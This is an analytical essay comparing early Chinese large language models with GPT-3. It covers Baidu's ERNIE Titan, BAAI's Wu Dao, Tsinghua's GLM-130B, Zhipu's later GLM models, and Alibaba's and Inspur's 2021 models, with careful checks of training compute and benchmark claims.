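The model restores the relation by working out from the sentence how Paris and France are connected, and it can use the fact to restore the missing words. Sun and colleagues hoped that this would improve the model's memory for facts and its reasoning. However, the knowledge graph supplied only 0.7 billion of about 540 billion training tokens, and it made up less than 1% of the mix even after the team weighted it tenfold.

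An English version of ERNIE 3.0 took first place on SuperGLUE, a set of English language-understanding tasks, on 3 July 2021. It scored 90.6, compared with 89.8 for humans. Ding and Xiao cite this as evidence that the best Chinese models were not far behind Western ones. The result is good evidence of skill at fine-tuning, the further training on each task that the leading SuperGLUE models had received. GPT-3 had scored only 71.8, but with 32 examples per task in the prompt and no further training. OpenAI wanted a model that needed no fine-tuning, and ERNIE 3.0's result is little evidence either way on whether Baidu could build one.

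### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

In December 2021 Baidu scaled the same design up to 260 billion parameters. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) calls the result the largest Chinese dense model at the time. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which had also taken part in PanGu-α, was a partner and provided Ascend chips.

Titan has 48 layers, half as many as GPT-3, and passes lists of numbers between them that are the same length as GPT-3's. When the engineers tried to lengthen these lists, one large table of parameters no longer fitted into the memory of a machine with eight 32-gigabyte chips, so they instead widened each layer's feed-forward block to four times its usual width relative to the length of the lists. These blocks hold around 230 billion of Titan's 260 billion parameters.

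Baidu trained Titan on Nvidia V100s in its own data centres and Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng. The Ascend chips were fast at large, regular calculations but slow to start small ones, so the small networks at the top of the model slowed the rest. The engineers gave those parts more chips and made the shapes of the calculations uniform. With the new layout, 22% more chips did more than twice as much work. The engineers also dealt with failing memory and sudden drops in communication speed, and wrote software that replaced faulty machines automatically. Wang and colleagues tested configurations of up to 1,920 Ascend chips, but they do not explain how they divided the final training run between the two sites.

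Titan also had two new training tasks. For the first, ERNIE 3.0 wrote continuations to the opening sentences of two million natural paragraphs, and Titan learned to tell the original paragraphs from the machine-written ones. Titan could then rank its own drafts and discard the least credible. For the second, the team labelled training texts with their genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length, so that users could later ask for these properties. This was an early attempt to make a model controllable, but it gave users only a few settings and could not replace post-training.

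### Online distillation

A model with 260 billion parameters is too expensive for most uses. Developers often deal with this by distilling the large model (the "teacher") into a small one (the "student"). Normally they finish training the teacher, then run it over a large amount of text again for each student. To avoid this extra work, Baidu's team trained the students while Titan was still being trained. At each step, Titan processed a batch of text for its own training, and the students were trained on the results of the same calculations.

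The students learned to imitate the model's attention patterns, meaning which words it relates to which others. A very large teacher is hard for a tiny student to imitate, so the team put a 24-layer "teacher assistant" between them. Imitating attention alone also leaves the last part of a student's final layer untrained, so the team added an extra layer during distillation and removed it afterwards.

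Baidu distilled its own model into five smaller "student" models with between 14 and 110 million parameters. The largest averaged 87.3 on five types of Chinese task, against 85.5 for an ordinary ERNIE 2.0 model of the same depth and width. A student with half as many layers ran twice as fast and scored 85.6. The smallest ran 8.5 times as fast but scored only 80.4. The faster models were useful to Baidu because it wanted to put language models into its search engine. Since Baidu was distilling its own model, this work has no bearing on whether Chinese companies copied US ones.

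### The claim of 68 best results

Wang and colleagues report that Titan beat the best previous models on 68 datasets. They count a dataset once for each kind of test they use it in, so the number of separate datasets is lower.

| Kind of test | Results | Training on the task first | Rivals, apart from ERNIE 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30 | Yes, on the full training set | Older, smaller models with up to 11 billion parameters |
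| "Few-shot" | 9 | Yes, on a small training set | Google's mT5-XXL and the 13-billion version of Yuan 1.0 |
| Zero-shot | 29 | No | CPM-1, PanGu-α (up to 13 billion), Yuan 1.0 (up to 245 billion) and, in one test, GPT-3 |

The next-best model in the fine-tuning tests was Titan's predecessor, ERNIE 3.0. Titan had 26 times as many parameters but beat it by less than one point on nearly every dataset. Some scores were already close to the maximum. On one news-classification test, for example, accuracy rose from 98.66% to 98.70%.

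In the few-shot tests, Baidu's team adjusted Titan's parameters on the examples, whereas few-shot in OpenAI's sense leaves the parameters unchanged. Titan did well on these tests. For instance, it scored 90.6% on identifying what pronouns refer to, against 82.4% for Yuan 1.0, though this was the small Yuan model, with a twentieth of Titan's parameters.

The zero-shot tests, which give the model no examples or further training, are closest to how people use a chatbot. Titan scored higher than the full-size Yuan 1.0 on all five that compared the two, by between 0.6 and 4.8 points. One of those leads, on a reading test, depends on averaging two measures. Titan gave exactly the right answer more often (16.6% against 5.6%), but Yuan's answers overlapped more with the right ones (49.2% against 44.2%).

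Only one of the 68 results included GPT-3. For that result, the team took a set of factual questions, removed those that required knowledge of China, and translated the rest into English for GPT-3. Titan answered 22.8% correctly and GPT-3 14.8%. Baidu also had people rate the two models' writing from 0 to 2 on prompts it had collected itself. Titan averaged 1.09 for accuracy and GPT-3 0.72, though on reasoning questions the two were almost equally poor, at 0.37 and 0.30.

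Small choices in the testing method had large effects on these scores. Testers can get a model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gives to each option, and there are several ways to compare them. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Titan scored 32.5% with the method OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and 53.8% with the best of the eight methods Baidu tried. The 13-billion-parameter version of Yuan 1.0 had scored 48.1%. On another test, which requires filling gaps in a passage with Chinese idioms, a rule against using the same idiom twice raised Titan's accuracy from 77.3% to 86.2%. Without this rule, Titan would have scored slightly below ERNIE 3.0. Baidu selected the methods on the same questions it reported, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

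The results suggest that Titan was among the best Chinese models of 2021, and perhaps the best, but they do not show that it matched GPT-3. Wang and colleagues write that Titan was "still in training" and that all their results came from an insufficiently trained model.

### How much compute Titan used

Ding and Xiao give two figures for Titan's training compute that differ by a factor of more than seven. Their text gives about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which would be almost exactly GPT-3's total. Their table lists 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 486 petaFLOP/s-days.

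The larger figure is a misreading. Ding and Xiao write that Baidu's researchers estimated 28 days of training on 2,048 V100 chips for Titan. The passage in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* is about the difficulty of training "a huge model like GPT-3". It gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for 300 billion tokens, and 28 days for that amount of work if the chips run at half their full speed. The arithmetic confirms which model this is:

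(3.14 × 10^23) / (6 × 3 × 10^11) ≈ 1.74 × 10^11 parameters.

The training compute attributed to Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan is actually GPT-3's. The figure fits a model of GPT-3's size, while a model with Titan's 260 billion parameters would need 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train on the same amount of text. The Titan paper turns to Titan itself in the paragraph after the figure, where it says that training Titan was even harder.

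The smaller figure has no better support in Baidu's paper, which gives neither a token count nor a compute total for Titan. By the compute rule, 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP corresponds to 27 billion tokens, or about one token for every ten parameters, which would be extremely few even by 2021 standards. Ding and Xiao's table is also unreliable for Baidu's models. It lists 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP for ERNIE 3.0, more than 9,000 times too low.

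At 30% of full speed, 1,920 Ascend chips would process 27 billion tokens in three or four days and 300 billion in about five weeks. More than five months passed between the two ERNIE papers, so the hardware does not rule out either figure. Titan's small advantage over ERNIE 3.0 after fine-tuning and the admission that training was insufficient both fit a short run better. But the small advantage is weak evidence, because many of the tests left little room for improvement.

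Titan's training compute is therefore unknown. Ding and Xiao present two Chinese runs of 2021 as matching GPT-3, and without Titan only Inspur's Yuan 1.0 is left. Huawei's PanGu-Σ slightly outscored Titan in Huawei's tests. It used a twelfth of Titan's compute if the larger figure is right, but more than half if the smaller one is, so nobody can say how much more efficient it was.

### Ernie Bot

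Baidu was better prepared to build a chatbot than most Chinese companies. In September 2021, it had published PLATO-XL, a dialogue model with 11 billion parameters. In January 2023, Ding and Xiao found four Chinese models they could apply to use. One was Baidu's Wenxin platform, which offered both the ERNIE and PLATO models.

On 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Baidu's chief executive Robin Li presented Ernie Bot in Beijing. It was the first answer to ChatGPT from a major Chinese technology company. Li showed recorded demonstrations instead of using the chatbot live, and only invited users could try it at first. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% in Hong Kong that day but recovered the next day, when early users reported that the product worked reasonably well. Ernie Bot became available to the general public at the end of August, when the government approved the first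 group of chatbots.

Baidu released ERNIE 4.0 in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4. Li said it was in no way inferior to GPT-4, though this was Baidu's own assessment. Baidu did not release the weights, and it charged users a monthly fee for ERNIE 4.0, its better model. In April 2024 Li still defended this approach and predicted that open models would keep falling further behind.

Less than a year later, Baidu changed course. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 became a worldwide success, Baidu announced that it would make Ernie Bot free and release its next model openly. It also connected its search engine to DeepSeek's model. Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 in March and published the weights on 30 June 2025 under a licence that permits commercial use. The largest text model in the family is a mixture-of-experts model with 300 billion parameters, 47 billion of them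 active. It has more parameters in total than Titan but uses less than a fifth as many for each token.

In November 2025 Baidu presented ERNIE 5.0, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and handles text, images, sound and video in one model. This time it did not publish the weights at launch. In January 2026 a version of the model ranked eighth for text on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. No other Chinese model ranked higher at the time. Voters do not always prefer the correct answer, but Baidu does not control the votes, and the result suggests that it could still build a competitive model.

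By the end of 2024, Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had several times as many monthly users as Baidu's Ernie Bot. Apple had reportedly held talks with Baidu about AI features for iPhones in China, but in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would work with his company.

### Why Baidu lost its lead

Baidu's own explanation for losing users is partly that its models were closed. After DeepSeek's success, Li told investors that releasing the best models openly greatly helps adoption, because people are curious and try them. This explanation makes sense for developers, who in 2023 and 2024 could download and adapt Alibaba's Qwen models but could only rent Baidu's. It does not explain why Doubao overtook Ernie Bot, since Doubao's model was also closed. ByteDance could promote Doubao through its popular apps and did not charge for it, which better explains why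 Baidu lost ordinary users.

Li has also argued that competition between models matters less than it seems, because China has too many models and they are worth little without applications. He may be partly right, but the view also suits a company that is losing that competition, and it does not explain Baidu's trouble with its own application, Ernie Bot.

US chip controls do little to explain what happened inside China, because they also applied to Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Baidu was better prepared than most, since it designs its own AI chips and had trained on Ascend hardware in 2021. The departures from the California lab also explain little. Baidu lost people who went on to do important work elsewhere, but a team in China built ERNIE, and Sun, Wang and many of their colleagues worked on both 2021 models.

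Baidu's lead may also never have been as large as it seemed. Its research in 2021 was strongest in fine-tuning models for particular tasks that a search company needs, such as classifying texts and finding answers in documents. Chatbots depend much more on a well-trained general model and on post-training, and Titan's developers said that year that it had not had enough training. If so, later Chinese competitors had less to catch up with than Titan's 260 billion parameters suggested. This explanation fits the technical record best, though Baidu's choices about price and access probably made the loss of its lead worse.

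## The Beijing Academy and Tsinghua University: Wu Dao, GLM and the company Zhipu

Another early group of Chinese models came from university researchers working with public money. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute, opened in November 2018. According to Ding and Xiao, its sponsors are China's Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city government and party committee. The Chinese state had usually funded research through separate grants, but at BAAI it brought scientists, money and computers together for a few large projects.

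BAAI had about a hundred researchers, many of them from Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021). Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi were among its partners, and people from Baidu and Xiaomi sat on its board. In autumn 2020, Tang Jie, a computer science professor at Tsinghua, started BAAI's Wu Dao project to train large models. He had previously worked at Cornell University and at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing. More than 100 scientists took part in Wu Dao, according to the news site Synced, and Alibaba engineers worked with them on some of the models.

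### CPM and Wu Dao 1.0

The first result was CPM, a small model with 2.6 billion parameters, released in December 2020. In *CPM*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) explain that they wanted a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3 because OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private and 93% of its training text was English. The team collected 100 gigabytes of Chinese text, mostly encyclopedia articles and web pages, and trained the model for two weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. Earlier Chinese models usually split text into single characters, so the team built a new vocabulary that also contains whole words.

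CPM trained for 20,000 steps, each on 3,072 passages of up to 1,024 tokens, or about 63 billion tokens in total. By the compute rule, this took about 9.8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a 320th of GPT-3's total. The model could do some tasks it had not been trained for. It chose the right topic for a news headline from four options 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was bad at answering questions about a Wikipedia passage, giving exactly the right answer less than 4% of the time even with an example in the prompt. It tended to write long, repetitive sentences instead of short answers.

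In March 2021 BAAI presented Wu Dao 1.0, a group of four models. One was CPM under a new name, another linked images with text, and a third dealt with proteins and genes. The fourth had 11.3 billion parameters and introduced the General Language Model (GLM), a design that Tang's group developed further. Synced reported that the renamed CPM had performed comparably to GPT-3 on 20 Chinese tasks, but this is doubtful. In a podcast interview that Alan Thompson republished as *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), Tang said that his team had not compared Wu Dao with GPT-3 because they could not get access to OpenAI's model.

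### The 1.75 trillion parameters of Wu Dao 2.0

BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0 on 1 June 2021 and called it the largest model in the world. It supposedly had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. English-language reports suggested that this was one model that could do everything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold. Ding and Xiao found that Wu Dao 2.0 was actually a series of models:

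- the language model CPM-2, with a dense version of 11 billion parameters and an MoE version of 198 billion;
- BriVL 2.0, which links images with text and has 5.3 billion parameters;
- the image generator CogView, with 4 billion parameters;
- M6, a model for text and images that Alibaba and Tsinghua built together.

A model with 1.75 trillion parameters did exist, but Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly describes it. Its developers later wrote in a report on a different model that it was sparse, with 480 experts, but they did not publish the number of active parameters. If almost all the parameters belong to the experts and each token passes through one expert per layer, 1.75 trillion / 480 ≈ 3.6 billion are active, about a fiftieth of GPT-3's size. Without the number of training tokens, this rough estimate is not enough to calculate the training compute.

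The main achievement was FastMoE, software that Tang's team wrote to train MoE models on ordinary graphics chips and on supercomputers. Until then, the only system that could train MoE models of this size depended on Google's own chips and programs. Sending tokens to different experts splits the work into many small calculations, so FastMoE first groups the tokens bound for the same expert and processes them together. Its main developer, Jiaao He, told Zeta Alpha (2021), a company that makes search software for researchers, that this is up to 47 times faster than processing them one by one.

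Tang said in the same interview that more parameters from MoE do not guarantee a better model. He also said that FastMoE still lacked functions for balancing the load between experts, without which many experts may learn little. The team may have balanced the load another way, but the missing functions are another reason not to infer much from the parameter count.

The team built very large models partly to test its machines. Tang said on the podcast that in June 2021 they had also run a model with 100 trillion parameters, but had not trained it to the point where it stopped improving. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," he said. The largest models ran on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer, with code that does not work on normal computers. BAAI offered no public access to the 1.75-trillion-parameter model because running it was too expensive, so outsiders could not test it.

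BAAI's method of gathering many scientists for one project also had a drawback. In April 2022, a 200-page survey of large models by nearly a hundred authors was found to contain more than ten plagiarised sections. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had given graduate students as little as a week to write a section. Ding and Xiao see the case as a sign that BAAI had trouble coordinating so many people and checking their work.

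### GLM-130B: design, data and hardware

Tang's group at Tsinghua decided in December 2021 to train a dense model comparable to GPT-3 and give it away. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training run in more detail than any other Chinese developer had published for a run of this size. The team chose 130 billion parameters because a model of that size just fits into the memory of one server with eight 40-gigabyte chips, which many universities could afford.

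GLM-130B learns by filling in blanks, whereas GPT-3 learns only by predicting the next token. In 30% of the training passages, the team removed short stretches of text that together made up 15% of the passage. In the other 70%, they removed a long stretch at the end, so the model had to continue the text much as GPT-3 does. In both cases the model writes the missing tokens one at a time, but it can read the remaining text in both directions, so its interpretation of an early word can depend on a later one.

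The training text consisted of 1.2 terabytes of English from the public Pile collection, 1 terabyte of Chinese from BAAI's WuDaoCorpora, and 250 gigabytes of Chinese web text that the team gathered. For 5% of the tokens, the team used question-and-answer versions of 74 existing datasets, with instructions, which was an early, small step towards post-training. The model trained on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English, between 6 May and 3 July 2022.

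The compute rule gives

6 × (1.3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^11) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 99% of GPT-3's total. Ding and Xiao list only 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly seven times less, and 96 Nvidia A100 chips. The 96 units were in fact servers with eight A100s each, so the run used 768 chips. Other details in the paper confirm this. One copy of the model occupied 32 chips, since the team cut each layer into four slices and the sequence of layers into eight stages. On 768 chips there is room for 24 copies. Each copy worked through 176 passages per step, and 24 × 176 gives exactly the batch of 4,224 passages that the paper reports. The paper's figure for electricity, 442.4 megawatt-hours, is what 768 chips rated at 400 watts use in 60 days.

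Ding and Xiao's compute figure is close to what 96 chips would do in 60 days at 30% of full speed, which suggests that they mistook the servers for chips. With only 96 chips, the run would have taken about a year.

The 176 portions also kept the pipeline busy. With p stages and m portions, the share of time that chips spend waiting is

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1) = 7 / 183 ≈ 3.8%.

The training run used 32.5% of the chips' theoretical capacity for useful computation. At that speed, training on 400 billion tokens would take about 46 days, but the run lasted 58. Zeng and colleagues write that hardware failures interrupted the run many times, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

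### What went wrong

The team needed about four months of failed attempts before the final run could start. It had looked for advice on training at this scale and found little public information about how GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had been trained or what had gone wrong. Besides a summary of the main problems in the paper, the team published its training notes and loss curves. The problems included:

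- January 2022: chips failed at random so often that the team had to test the cluster before every run.
- February: training was much slower than calculated, and the engineers had to rewrite basic operations.
- March: training did not resume correctly from saved copies, because the program that supplied the text had not saved its random seed.
- April: a trial failed after a week. Different stages of the pipeline had received different text, so the model compared its predictions with the wrong answers.
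- May and June: the team noticed, close to halfway through the final run, that it had mixed up the instruction datasets. It switched to the right ones and carried on.

In March the team was also short of chips, so it tried whatever hardware it could borrow, including Huawei's Ascend 910, the Sunway supercomputer and processors from the Chinese company Hygon. It got the training code to work on all of them, but had to adapt it for each one. The final run used Nvidia chips.

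The hardest problem was unstable training. The loss should fall slowly, but in very large models it sometimes jumps without warning. Training can recover from some of these jumps, but others ruin the run. The team had more than 30 failed trials at this scale and found several causes.

One problem was that the numbers passed from layer to layer grew too large in the deeper layers. Models contain normalisation steps that rescale these numbers, and these steps can go in several places. The usual arrangement failed, and so did one the group had invented for CogView. DeepNorm, a method Microsoft researchers had published only that March, kept the numbers within bounds.

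Another cause was that the attention operation produced scores too large for the 16-bit number format. The team switched to 32 bits for this calculation and kept 16 bits for most others, which saved memory and time.

The third fix concerned the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The team noticed that the gradients, which determine how each parameter changes, spiked a few steps before each collapse, mostly in the embedding layer. It therefore cut that layer's gradients to a tenth of their size, a technique it had first used for CogView. In the final run the loss rose uncontrollably only three times, all late, and reducing the layer's gradients further helped each time.

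This record is the best evidence from the early Chinese models of what developers learn from a large training run. Tang's group had already announced a 1.75-trillion-parameter model, ten times the size of GPT-3. Yet Zeng and colleagues write that they had "significantly underestimated" the difficulty of training a dense model with over 100 billion parameters. The earlier model had evidently not prepared them for it, which is a strong reason not to treat trillion-parameter MoE models as proof of experience comparable to OpenAI's. The work on CogView, which had only 4 billion parameters, turned out to be useful.

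The record also shows that a team can write down part of its tacit knowledge. Anyone who reads the notes can use 32-bit attention scores from the first day. Readers will find it harder to learn from the notes how to find the next fault, such as a mismatch between text and answers that looks like another unstable run.

Labs outside China had similar trouble. Two models released in 2022, OPT-175B from Meta and BLOOM from an international group of researchers, had the same jumps in the loss during training. Meta's engineers skipped batches of text and adjusted the settings by hand. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, neither model beat GPT-3. OpenAI had know-how in 2020 that others, including Meta, were still working out two years later, so the Tsinghua team's struggles do not show a specifically Chinese lack of skill.

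### Scores against GPT-3

The table shows the main English results.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | GLM-130B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions, % correct) | 5 | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage, % correct) | 0 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| BIG-bench-lite (24 varied tasks, score) | 0 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| BIG-bench-lite | 1 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| BIG-bench-lite | 3 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0 | 0.634 | 0.742 |

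The MMLU result is the most informative because it compares the models with examples in the prompt, which is how OpenAI intended GPT-3 to work. GLM-130B and GPT-3 are practically equal on this test, although only half of GLM-130B's training text was English. GLM-130B's score was still rising when the team, which had the cluster for only 60 days, had to stop training.

Some of GLM-130B's other leads over GPT-3 are less impressive than they look. GLM-130B trained on the Pile's training portion, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-3 before the Pile existed. GLM-130B's advantage on LAMBADA comes from reading in both directions, and a version that reads only forwards did about as well as GPT-3. Its big lead on BIG-bench-lite when given no examples shrinks to two points when given three. Zeng and colleagues think the instruction data may have made the model better at answering without examples and worse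 at learning from them.

The team compared GLM-130B with Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan on 12 Chinese-language datasets, without giving the models examples, and reported that GLM-130B scored higher on all of them. Its lead was largest on two reading tests in which the model writes out its answer, and the team suspects that these tests suit a model trained to fill in blanks. The developers ran all these comparisons themselves, but they published the test code and let researchers apply for the parameters, so outsiders could check the results. Outsiders could not do this with Titan or the largest PanGu-α.

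GLM-130B is therefore good evidence that a Chinese team could match GPT-3 with about the same compute. It finished training 26 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a longer gap than the 11 to 19 months that the 2021 announcements suggest. By then, DeepMind's Chinchilla had scored far higher on MMLU.

### Zhipu and ChatGLM

The project almost failed for lack of chips. Zeng and colleagues write that at first no organisation wanted to sponsor such a big project and let the results be released for free. On 26 April 2022, ten days before the run began, they got the cluster from Zhipu, a start-up that came out of Tang's group at Tsinghua in 2019 and is now called Z.ai. Three of the students who built the model had interned at Zhipu.

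Zhipu turned the research into a chatbot, ChatGLM, which appeared on 14 March 2023, two days before Ernie Bot. ChatGLM was the dialogue model built on GLM-130B, according to lecture slides by Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group (Tsinghua KEG, 2023). Zhipu also released a version with 6 billion parameters that ran on a single consumer graphics card.

In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on the Entity List, the same trade blacklist that had cut Huawei off from its chip supplier. A year later Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong. According to its prospectus, it had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024 and spent about 2.2 billion, seven times as much, on research and development, mostly on computing power. In 2022 the Tsinghua students had needed a sponsor for two months on 768 chips, and Zhipu now had investors to pay for computing that cost far more than its revenue.

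### GLM-5 and the delays of 2026

Zhipu released several versions of its GLM-5 model in 2026. In April it published GLM-5.1 and raised its prices. The company claimed that the model could work on one task for eight hours and was the first Chinese model to beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, a software development test, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). GLM-5.2 followed on 16 June. It can take in a million tokens at once, about 500 times as many as GLM-130B, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*.

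GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, has the same design as GLM-5.2, an MoE model with 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Zhipu improved the model through more post-training. The company says it came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in programming and in carrying out long tasks, Xu reports in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*. Zhipu withheld the weights for two weeks while security partners tested how well the model could attack computer systems, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

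Zhipu had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 with about 3 trillion parameters, but the model is late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the delay was partly because US companies had become better at blocking distillation of their models. Some accounts blame US chip rules for the delay so far, whereas the article describes new US limits on renting chips abroad as a further threat. Zhipu hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the limits could push the release into early 2027 or later. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

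All of this comes from insiders, as KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) notes, and Zhipu did not respond to questions. If the account is right, Zhipu's recent progress depended partly on the outputs of US models, and it is hard to tell from GLM-5.3's scores how much of its ability the team could have produced alone. This is especially true because the gains came from post-training, where other models' answers are most useful.

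### From the 2021 team to today's models

The continuity in people is easier to establish. Tang led Wu Dao and GLM-130B and is Zhipu's chief scientist. Zhang Peng, the company's chief executive, was a technical adviser on GLM-130B. Aohan Zeng worked on FastMoE as a student in 2021, ran the training of GLM-130B with Xiao Liu a year later, and is the first author named in Zhipu's 2025 report on GLM-4.5. At least in this case, people who learned from the early failures stayed to build the later models.

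The methods have changed more. GLM-130B was dense, while the GLM-5 models are mixtures of experts, like the 1.75-trillion-parameter model of 2021. This similarity does not show that today's models descend technically from that one, because by 2026 most large Chinese developers used such designs and could learn them from many published sources. The team more likely kept the ability it developed in those years to run large clusters and find out why training fails.

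Some of that experience also reached other companies, including Moonshot AI, whose founder, Yang Zhilin, co-wrote the papers on WuDaoCorpora and FastMoE.

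## Alibaba and Inspur: M6, Yuan 1.0 and Qwen

In October 2021, Alibaba and Inspur published papers on record-sized models within two days of each other. Alibaba's M6-10T had 10 trillion parameters and Inspur's Yuan 1.0 had 245 billion, but Yuan 1.0 took roughly 50 times as much computation to train. Five years later, Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models in the world, while Inspur is still known mainly for its servers.

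### PLUG and the first M6 models

Alibaba released PLUG, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, in April 2021. It has 24 layers for reading text and 6 for writing it, according to Alibaba's project page *PLUG*, and it set a new best score on CLUE, a set of Chinese language tests. Alibaba trained it on 128 Nvidia A100 chips and cut the run from 120 days to 35. Ding and Xiao estimate that the run used 427 petaFLOP/s-days, about 12% of GPT-3's total, and cite it as evidence that a lack of compute held Chinese models back. By the compute rule, their estimate corresponds to about 230 billion tokens, or more than eight per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. PLUG was therefore fairly small, but probably not undertrained by the standards of 2021.

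The M6 models, which Alibaba began developing with Tsinghua University, were nominally much bigger. *M6* (Lin, Men and colleagues, 2021) describes the first ones, trained on 292 gigabytes of text and 1.9 terabytes of images, including eight million pictures from online shops. Alibaba could use such a model to write product descriptions, for example.

M6 came in a dense version with 10 billion parameters and an MoE version with 100 billion. The MoE version has the same number of layers and the same width as the smallest M6 model, which has only 327 million parameters, but it has 1,024 experts per layer. Because it routes each token to only a few of them, it uses little more computation per token than the smallest model, and far less than the dense 10-billion-parameter version.

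In May 2021 the team trained a model with more than a trillion parameters on 480 Nvidia V100 chips. *M6-T* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also tested two common assumptions about MoE models. One was that developers should penalise a model during training if it sends too many tokens to the same experts. In Alibaba's test this penalty evened out the load but made the model's predictions slightly worse. The lack of load balancing in Tsinghua's FastMoE software may therefore have done less harm than expected.

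The other assumption, that sending each token to a single expert was enough, came from Google's Switch Transformers paper. In Alibaba's tests, two experts per token worked clearly better than one, and four worked a little better still. But choosing the best four one after another is slow, so Alibaba's researchers divided the experts into groups and chose the best one in every group at the same time. At a trillion parameters, the model learned about five times faster than one of the same size with ordinary routing. Alibaba's researchers had reproduced and improved Google's method within four months of its publication.

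### Ten trillion parameters in ten days

The main obstacle to a model with 10 trillion parameters is memory. In a 16-bit number format the parameters alone take up 20 terabytes, and 512 V100 chips with 32 gigabytes each hold only about 16. The rest has to go into the host computers' ordinary memory, and moving it back and forth takes up most of the time. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, avoided much of this with a method they call "Pseudo-to-Real":

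1. They built a model whose 48 layers all use the same parameters. It carries out the calculations of the full model but stores only one layer, so it fits on 256 chips. A training step took 14 seconds.
2. To decide when to move on, they could turn this into the full model for about half an hour and see how fast the loss fell. They then went back to the shared version and trained it for the same time. Once the full model improved faster, it was time to switch.
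3. They copied the shared layer 48 times and trained the copies separately on 512 chips, so that each layer could learn something different. A step now took about 180 seconds.

The team also kept as many parameters as possible on the chips instead of moving them all off. In a test with a 78-billion-parameter model, this halved the time per step.

The run took about ten days and 15,000 steps. At the speeds given, about 11,000 of those steps were spent on the version with shared parameters and took less than two days. The model had 10 trillion separate parameters only for the remaining 4,000 or so steps.

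Ding and Xiao put M6-10T's training compute at 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a 57th of GPT-3's. This looks like a rough estimate from the hardware. They give the same figure for M6-T, and it is a tenth of what the chips could have done at full speed:

512 chips × (1.25 × 10^14 operations per second) × 864,000 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Even this upper limit is less than a fifth of GPT-3's total, so the conclusion does not depend on the estimate.

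Training needed so little computation partly because each token uses only a small part of the model. Each layer has 10,240 experts in 80 groups, and a token is processed by at most one expert per group, or less than 1% of the total. The model was also trained on little text. With 8 passages per chip, 15,000 steps cover at most 61 million passages. If these were 512 tokens long, as in the team's smaller experiments, that is about 31 billion tokens, a tenth of the amount used to train GPT-3.

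Lin and colleagues reported that M6-10T predicted text better than M6-T after the same number of training examples, but left open whether it was better at actual tasks. Their smaller experiments give some reason to doubt that it was. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the new method was only marginally better than the team's 350-million-parameter model at predicting Wikipedia text, and was worse at summarising news. The method did save time, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model did better with it than without it when training time was equal. M6-10T is good evidence that Alibaba's engineers could do a lot with a small cluster, but training it gave them no experience of a run as long and expensive as GPT-3's.

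### Inspur's Yuan 1.0

Inspur, a server maker, trained Yuan 1.0, a dense model with 245.7 billion parameters, on 180 billion tokens using 2,128 graphics chips. It designed the model around the hardware. Wu and colleagues calculated how a model's shape affects the time that chips spend exchanging data or waiting for one another, and concluded that fewer, wider layers are more efficient. Yuan 1.0 therefore has 76 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and each one is wider. The engineers spread each copy of the model over 38 pipeline stages with 8 chips each, and trained seven copies in parallel. They split each copy's batch into 480 portions, so by the team's formula the chips spent about 8% as much time waiting as working (37 / 480).

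Wu and colleagues report that the cluster ran at 45% of its theoretical speed. If that figure counts the recomputation of intermediate results, as their compute total does, the share without it was about 34%, close to the 32.5% that the Tsinghua team reached with GLM-130B the following year.

Because of this recomputation, Inspur's 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days are not comparable with GPT-3's roughly 3,650. On the same basis as GPT-3, the compute rule gives

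6 × (2.457 × 10^11) × (1.8 × 10^11) ≈ 2.65 × 10^23 FLOP,

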